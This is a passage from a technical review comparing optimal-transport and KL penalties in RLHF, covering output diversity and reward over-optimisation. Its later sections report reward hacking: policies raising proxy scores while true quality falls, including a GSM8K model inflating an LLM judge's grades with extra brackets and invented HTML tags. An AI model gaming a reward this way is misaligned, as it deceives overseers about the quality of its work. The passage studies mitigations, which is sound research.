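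Na and colleagues also compared models at several sampling temperatures on HH-RLHF, and WPR had the best win rates against KL. Higher temperatures make responses more varied, so the comparison shows how well the models maintain quality under more random sampling. It doesn't measure variety, because GPT-4o judges one response from each model at a time, and a model that gave the same good reply every time would do equally well.

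A direct test of diversity, requiring no further training, would be to sample ten or more responses to each prompt from the WPR and KL models and count the distinct answers. On the APPS programming problems, sampling more attempts from the two trained models would give pass@k alongside the published pass@1.

For ENIGMA, the available figures are entropies. Seneque and colleagues list them after 2,000 training steps, together with other diagnostics.

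| Run | Entropy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, format reward | 0.206 |
| GRPO, format reward and noise | 0.351 |
| ENIGMA, high index | 0.112 |
| ENIGMA, low index | 0.139 |

Both ENIGMA runs have lower entropy than both GRPO runs, but the transport penalty may not be the reason. ENIGMA gives its extra reward only to completions whose entropy is below the 80th percentile, which directly favours confident text. Its mutual-information loss, which favours completions closely tied to their own prompts, could also lower entropy. The GRPO run with only the format reward had stopped learning by step 2,000, so training was no longer narrowing its output. The list has no figure for the starting model, so it doesn't show how much entropy any run lost.

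The design of ENIGMA's penalty is another reason to doubt that it protects diversity. Both models process completions generated by the policy, so if the policy generated the same completion four times for a prompt, each set would contain four copies of one vector, and the penalty could still be close to zero.

WPR's penalty is better suited to detecting narrowing because it compares the two models' full next-token distributions. However, it penalises the policy only lightly for concentrating on one of several close tokens.

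### Methods that reward diversity directly

Methods designed to preserve diversity indicate how much diversity training can lose and recover. DS-GRPO, by Gai and colleagues, modifies the advantages in GRPO. For a correct answer, it subtracts a small multiple of the answer's log-probability, so rare correct answers gain more. For a wrong answer, it adds a small multiple of the log-probability, so rare wrong answers lose more. The table shows the change in pass@k relative to the starting model for ordinary GRPO and DS-GRPO.

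| Attempts (k) | GRPO | DS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 16 | +7.45 | +7.41 |
| 128 | +10.25 | +9.81 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 2,048 | +0.71 | +3.98 |
| 3,072 | −1.44 | +2.67 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

GRPO scores below the starting model only when a user can make thousands of attempts. A test that stopped at 128 attempts would have shown GRPO's largest gain and no loss. DS-GRPO scores above the starting model throughout, but slightly below GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, DS-GRPO raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points over GRPO.

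An ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards variety in right and wrong answers alike, was less reliable. Gai and colleagues tested it on four tasks, including Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average number of different correct solutions to each problem.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
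| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

This pattern may be relevant to WPR, whose entropic cost also contains an entropy bonus. Extra variety from this bonus could help with summaries, which have many acceptable versions, but reduce accuracy on problems with few right answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that the KL optimum gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, MARA, picks a good, common answer as an anchor. Every answer with a reward above a threshold then receives the anchor's reward, plus β times the amount by which the anchor's log-probability exceeds that answer's under the reference model. On the task of outputting 1 or 2, the model learned in many MARA runs to produce both numbers about equally often. On user prompts, MARA with forward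 KL produced 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, but both had an embedding spread of 0.193.

Li, Zhang and colleagues reward differences in meaning with a method called DARLING. It samples eight responses to each prompt and multiplies each response's quality reward by a diversity score from a classifier. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts and compared DARLING with GRPO and with a variant of GRPO that gives higher rewards to unlikely responses. They measured quality by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

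| Model and training | Win rate (%) | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, starting model | 31.9 | 5.28 | 93.9 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 | 92.8 |
| GRPO, unlikely responses favoured | 45.6 | 3.53 | 93.2 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, starting model | 44.6 | 2.95 | 91.7 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 2.31 | 94.6 |
| GRPO, unlikely responses favoured | 69.5 | 3.15 | 95.2 |
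| DARLING | 80.4 | 4.26 | 95.3 |

On the smaller model, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers by 61%, but the n-gram measure of diversity fell by only 1.1 points. On the larger model, the n-gram measure rose as the number of distinct answers fell. Favouring unlikely responses restored some distinct answers but lowered the win rate, whereas DARLING increased both the number of distinct answers and the win rate.

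DARLING's score for distinct answers may be somewhat inflated. The benchmark counts distinct answers using a classifier trained on the same human annotations as the classifier in DARLING's reward, so training could exploit errors that the two share. The higher win rates don't depend on either classifier.

In one published example, DARLING training made the model's answers more varied but may have made it worse at following instructions. When a user asked for a single online shop that sells leather wallets, the 70B starting model named Amazon in all four samples. After training, the model named Bellroy twice, Fossil once and Coach once. It also justified each choice at length, although the user had asked not to hear its reasoning.

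DARLING's classifier resembles a ground cost of 0 between responses with the same meaning and 1 between all others. But DARLING compares the policy's responses with one another, while a transport penalty compares the policy with the reference model it started from. The penalty therefore doesn't reward the policy for becoming more varied than that model. Under DARLING, the 70B model went from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26.

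## Effects on reward hacking

Reward hacking is visible when the training reward keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. The four-word example suggested that a transport penalty helps most when errors in the reward occur on text that is far from what the reference model writes, as measured by the ground cost.

### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) tracked two scores during training. The policy maximised the score from one reward model, the proxy, while a stronger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. As the policy drifted from its starting model, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation.

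Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same separation in a half-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty. Under PPO, the gold score peaked 1.20 above its starting value, when the KL from the initial model was about 27 and the proxy score had risen by 2.35.

Weakening the KL penalty on a faulty reward doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates exact results for a choice among five outputs. One faulty reward greatly overrates two outputs that the starting model produces only 4% of the time. As the penalty weakens, the best policy's true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Another faulty reward overrates the most common output, and the true reward falls from the start.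 A reward that is too high by the same amount for every output does no harm, because it still ranks the outputs correctly.

Over-optimisation also occurs in the four-word example. As before, the reward of 0.5 for "kitten" is correct and the reward of 0.9 for "table" is a mistake, so only "kitten" earns true reward. The reference policy has a training reward of 0.095 and a true reward of 0.050.

| β | KL, training reward | KL, true reward | Transport, training reward | Transport, true reward |
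|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.072 | 0.395 | 0.350 |
| 0.7 | 0.214 | 0.083 | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| 0.45 | 0.318 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.490 | 0.111 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.884 | 0.018 | 0.900 | 0 |

As β decreases, true reward under the KL penalty peaks near β = 0.3 and then declines smoothly. Under the transport penalty, it peaks three times as high, then drops from 0.350 to 0.050 as β falls past 0.5, because probability moves only when the reward gain exceeds a threshold. Someone who lowered β in steps and monitored only the training reward would get no warning of this drop.

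### What each penalty guarantees

Write r for the training reward, r* for the true reward and e = r − r* for the error. Suppose that the error changes by at most L per unit of ground cost, so that e(y) − e(y′) ≤ L · C(y, y′) for every pair of responses. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If β ≥ L, the best policy π under an exact transport penalty is never truly worse than the reference:

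1. The reference has a penalty of zero and π scores at least as well, so π gains at least β · W(π, π_ref) in training reward.
2. Moving probability from the reference to π along the cheapest plan raises the average error by at most L · W(π, π_ref).
3. The gain in true reward is the gain in training reward minus the rise in error, so it is at least (β − L) · W(π, π_ref), which is never negative.

Only line 1 uses the optimality of π, so the result holds for any policy whose penalised score is at least the reference's, even if training has not fully optimised it. With the uncorrected entropic cost, the reference no longer has the lowest penalty, and the guaranteed gain shrinks by up to β/λ times the policy's entropy.

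A similar argument works for KL under a different assumption, that the error e is sub-Gaussian over the reference model's own responses. This means that the average of exp(s · (e − mean)) is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s. Roughly, the error varies around its mean no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which Wang and colleagues also use to relate reward error to drift, then limits the rise in average error to β · KL + σ²/(2β). The best policy gains at least β · KL in training reward, so its true reward can fall by at most σ²/(2β).

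This bound shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. Choosing the best s for each policy limits the rise in error to σ · √(2 · KL). However large β is, this limit exceeds the penalty β · KL when the drift is small enough, so the bound cannot rule out a small harmful change in the policy. The transport limit, L · W, is proportional to the distance W, so with a large enough β the transport penalty is at least as large as the limit at every distance.

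Wahi calls this kind of limit an error envelope, an upper bound on the reward's error that depends on how far the policy has drifted. He measures drift by KL. For example, if the error lies in an interval of width M, its average changes by at most M · √(KL/2), which is the sub-Gaussian limit with σ = M/2.

He also shows that distance alone isn't enough to rank policies by risk. In one example, three outputs start out equally likely and all have a true value of 0, but the proxy scores the second output 1 and the others 0. A policy that shifts probability towards the first output can reach a KL divergence of 0.280 from the starting policy and still lower the average error. Another policy shifts probability towards the second output and raises the error from 0.33 to 0.40, with a KL divergence of only 0.013.

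KL can fail badly without the sub-Gaussian assumption. Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the error has heavy tails, some policies reach arbitrarily high training reward at very low KL while being no better than the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above one million once in 10,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average error by about 100 or more, but its KL from the reference model is only about 0.003.

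A real model has finitely many possible responses because their length is limited, so some finite σ always exists, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful. A transport penalty is no safer against such errors unless its ground cost takes equally extreme values. If the ground cost between any two responses is at most 1, β must be at least as large as the biggest difference in error, because the transport bound, unlike the KL bound, doesn't account for how rarely the reference model produces a response.

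In the four-word example, "table" has an error of 0.9 and is at distance 1.0 from every other word, so L = 0.9. At β = 1, the guaranteed gain in true reward is (1 − 0.9) × 0.12 = 0.012, while the actual gain is 0.30. The guarantee is also stricter than necessary, because true reward falls below the reference's only when β is below 0.4. For KL, the smallest valid σ is about 0.35, which allows a loss of up to 0.062 at β = 1. This is more than the reference's entire true reward of 0.050, so the bound does not exclude any possible loss. The KL policy actually gains 0.022 and becomes worse than the reference only when β is below about 0.14.

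In this example, no probability moves once β exceeds 2.5, so the transport guarantee is useful for β between 0.9 and 2.5. If the picture showed an adult cat and the reward for kitten were also a mistake, L would be 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The useful range would then disappear, and the only policy guaranteed to be safe would be the reference itself.

### Where the transport guarantee breaks

Adding "not" to a sentence may barely change its embedding but reverse its value. Suppose the embeddings of "these medicines are safe together" and "these medicines are not safe together" are 0.05 apart, and the second sentence is true. The reward model scores the false sentence 0.01 higher, although its true value is 1 lower. The reward model's error then changes by 1.01 over a distance of 0.05, so the error's Lipschitz constant L is at least 20.

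At β = 0.1, moving from the true sentence to the false one adds a penalty of 0.005 but raises the reward by 0.01, so the best policy makes the move. A β above 0.2 would block this move, but the guarantee requires β ≥ 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty for any move longer than 0.05 would then exceed the largest possible gain in reward, and the policy would hardly learn anything. Negation is a problem only where the reward model fails to detect it, because L depends on the reward model's error and not on the true reward alone.

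Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that true reward changes gradually with the distance between responses. This assumption looks especially doubtful for tasks with exact answers. They concede that in reasoning tasks, one could argue that only a single answer in a specific format deserves any reward.

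The proof also compares distributions over whole responses, while WPR adds up token-level distances. The argument still works for exact token-level distances if L instead limits how much the expected error of the finished response changes, per unit of token distance, when one token is swapped for another and the reference model writes the rest. This limit must hold after every possible opening, including one where the next word is either "safe" or "unsafe".

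The coefficients in the WPR experiments would satisfy this condition only with a very accurate reward model. With β = 0.05 on TL;DR, swapping two typical candidate tokens, about 3.7 apart, would have to change the expected error by no more than 0.19. With β = 0.0005 on HH-RLHF, the limit at the same distance would be 0.002. Training also doesn't use the exact distance in the proof, because WPR's Sinkhorn iterations are truncated and only partly converged.

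L is unknown in practice because calculating it requires the true reward. A developer could estimate it by scoring sampled responses with both the training reward and a stronger judge, then dividing the difference in error between each pair of responses by the pair's ground cost. The largest ratio tends to underestimate L, since the sample may miss the worst pairs, including those with responses that only a trained policy would produce. Wang and colleagues use a similar pilot sample to set the strength of their method.

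### Evidence from WPR and ENIGMA

The main experiments on WPR and ENIGMA don't plot training reward against an independent true reward, so they don't show whether either transport penalty delays over-optimisation. The higher win rates that Na and colleagues report for WPR could mean that the policy exploited the reward model less, or that it learned more from the parts of the reward that were correct. Recording the reward model's score and the win rate at several checkpoints, for both WPR and KL, would help separate these explanations. WPR's code-generation scores can't distinguish between them, because unit tests determine both the reward and the final measure.

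In the ENIGMA paper's GRPO run with only the format reward, the TruthfulQA score fell by 0.020. This is consistent with the policy learning the format without becoming more truthful, but a drop this small could be due to chance, so the result is at most suggestive of reward hacking.

The TruthfulQA results also give no clear support to the transport penalty. The score fell much further in one of the two runs that Seneque and colleagues trained with transport, so if a lower score counts as evidence of hacking, the penalty did not prevent hacking in that run.

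### Transport around the reward model

Wang and colleagues directly tested optimal transport as a remedy for over-optimisation, applying it to the reward instead of the policy. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), considers every distribution over reward functions within a transport distance δ of the learned reward. A policy's regret is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for the same distribution, and DRRO minimises the largest regret across these distributions.

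The learned reward is a single function, so only one coupling connects it with any given distribution over reward functions. The transport condition therefore requires only that, for each prompt, the average rewards differ from the learned ones by a total of at most δ. The ground cost depends on the scores, not on what the responses mean.

For a policy with probabilities π(i) and learned rewards r(i), the largest regret is

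δ + max over i of (r(i) − δ · π(i)) − Σ π(i) · r(i).

The middle term is large when a response has a high score but a low probability, so DRRO spreads probability over several high-scoring responses. With δ = 1 in the four-word example, the best policy gives "table" a probability of 0.70 and "kitten" 0.30. These values don't depend on the reference probabilities, and as δ grows, the best policy approaches a uniform distribution. DRRO therefore hedges against errors in the reward without keeping the policy near its starting model.

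DRRO adds a bonus to GRPO's reward when a response scores well but has low probability. The best-performing version raises δ as the policy's KL divergence from the initial model grows, on the reasoning that the reward model becomes less reliable. The training loss has no KL penalty.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with prompts from HH-RLHF. One reward model supplied the training reward. A larger one, which agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs, supplied the gold score. The table gives averages over five seeds at the point where each method's gold score peaked. Both scores are measured relative to the initial model. Ordinary robust optimisation maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case regret.

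| Method | Peak gold score | Training score at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| DRRO, fixed δ | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| DRRO, growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

DRRO with a growing δ reached a gold score 0.16 higher than GRPO's, with a lower training score and lower KL. Its training score exceeded its gold score by 1.10, compared with 1.15 for PPO and 1.53 for GRPO. Wahi warns that such gaps depend on the scales of the two rewards.

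The comparison uses the best point on each curve, which a developer could not find without a gold reward. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to tune DRRO's settings, so a fairer test of generalisation would use a third evaluator. No run used an ordinary KL penalty, so the results don't show whether DRRO is better than this usual remedy.

### Correlated rewards and the chi-squared penalty

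In 2025, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan introduced an approach that assumes the training reward is correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, instead of assuming that the error changes gradually. They define reward hacking as optimising such a training reward and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. Their method, ORPO, subtracts from the training reward a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

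Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise against the worst true reward with a given correlation ρ. Let G be the policy's gain in training reward, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. The gain in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, is at least

ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

The true reward has a part that follows the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part gains ρ · G. The policy's total change from the reference has size √χ², and its component in the direction of the proxy has size G. In the worst case, all the remaining change lowers the uncorrelated part.

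The four-word example shows how this bound differs from the transport guarantee. The training and true rewards have a correlation of 0.57 under the reference. For the KL policy with β ≈ 0.37, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.057 in true reward, which equals the actual gain. For the transport policy with β = 1, which has the same training reward, the bound allows a loss of 0.09, although true reward actually rises by 0.30. The bound is pessimistic here because the chi-squared divergence penalizes the large move from cat to kitten without accounting for how close the two words are.

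Liu and colleagues tested the method, which they call Max-Min, on four simulated control problems and one language-model task. In the language task, a 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the training reward and an 8-billion-parameter one supplied the true reward. The table shows the true reward on each task's own scale, averaged over five seeds. The fourth column shows ORPO with a better-trained estimate of the divergence.

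| Task | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better estimate | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic response | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

In the pandemic task, the policy trained with ORPO hacked the reward despite the penalty. The training reward rose from −12.01 to −10.61 while the true reward fell. ORPO estimates the divergence with a network, and training that network for longer was enough to raise the true reward above the reference policy's. A penalty with a sound formula can therefore fail if it is computed badly during training. The same problem could affect WPR, which uses short Sinkhorn runs.

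On the language task, Max-Min had a much better worst-case score than ORPO (−0.10 against −1.84) but a lower true reward. ORPO had an advantage in this comparison because its settings were tuned using the true reward, while Max-Min's were tuned using the worst-case score. Both did better than an ensemble of reward models, which reached 16.12.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues assume that similar responses have similar true worth, which is close to the assumption behind the transport guarantee. A reward that changes sharply between similar responses must then be wrong about at least one of them, so they conclude that training should avoid sharp peaks in the reward. Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training towards flatter regions. It does not need a distance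 between responses during training, although the theory behind it does. It also does not protect against regions where the reward is flat but wrong.

One experiment compared the method with a KL penalty in a setting where hacking was severe. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained to solve GSM8K problems. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives percentage accuracy on test problems.

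| Regularisation | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's judge scores rose sharply while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to raise its scores by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation did better still. With the rule-based reward, which is harder to exploit, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points. The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds, but no variation is reported for the larger model.

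Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced with the current policy. On TL;DR summaries, a gold reward model scored a one-billion-parameter model's outputs above the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets. In theory, training with several resets has the same optimum as training with one weaker KL penalty, but no fixed coefficient they tried matched the result with resets. The path training takes can therefore matter as much as the optimum, so a transport penalty's effects may be hard to predict from its formula.

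Gradient regularisation might work well alongside a transport penalty. If the training reward changes by at most A per unit of ground cost and the true reward by at most B, the difference between them changes by at most A + B per unit. Keeping the policy in regions where the training reward is flat would lower A there, which might allow a smaller β. This is a conjecture, because the transport proof needs the limit to hold wherever probability moves.

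The GSM8K experiment with a language-model judge would also suit a direct test of WPR, because the rule-based check supplies the true reward, hacking is severe without a penalty, and KL results already exist. The experimenter would train with several coefficients and plot judge score against accuracy for WPR, KL and WPR with a shuffled cost table. The exploit would be a demanding test of the ground cost. If the embeddings of the extra brackets and tags that inflate the judge's score lie close to those of ordinary formatting tokens, WPR would penalize the exploit only slightly.
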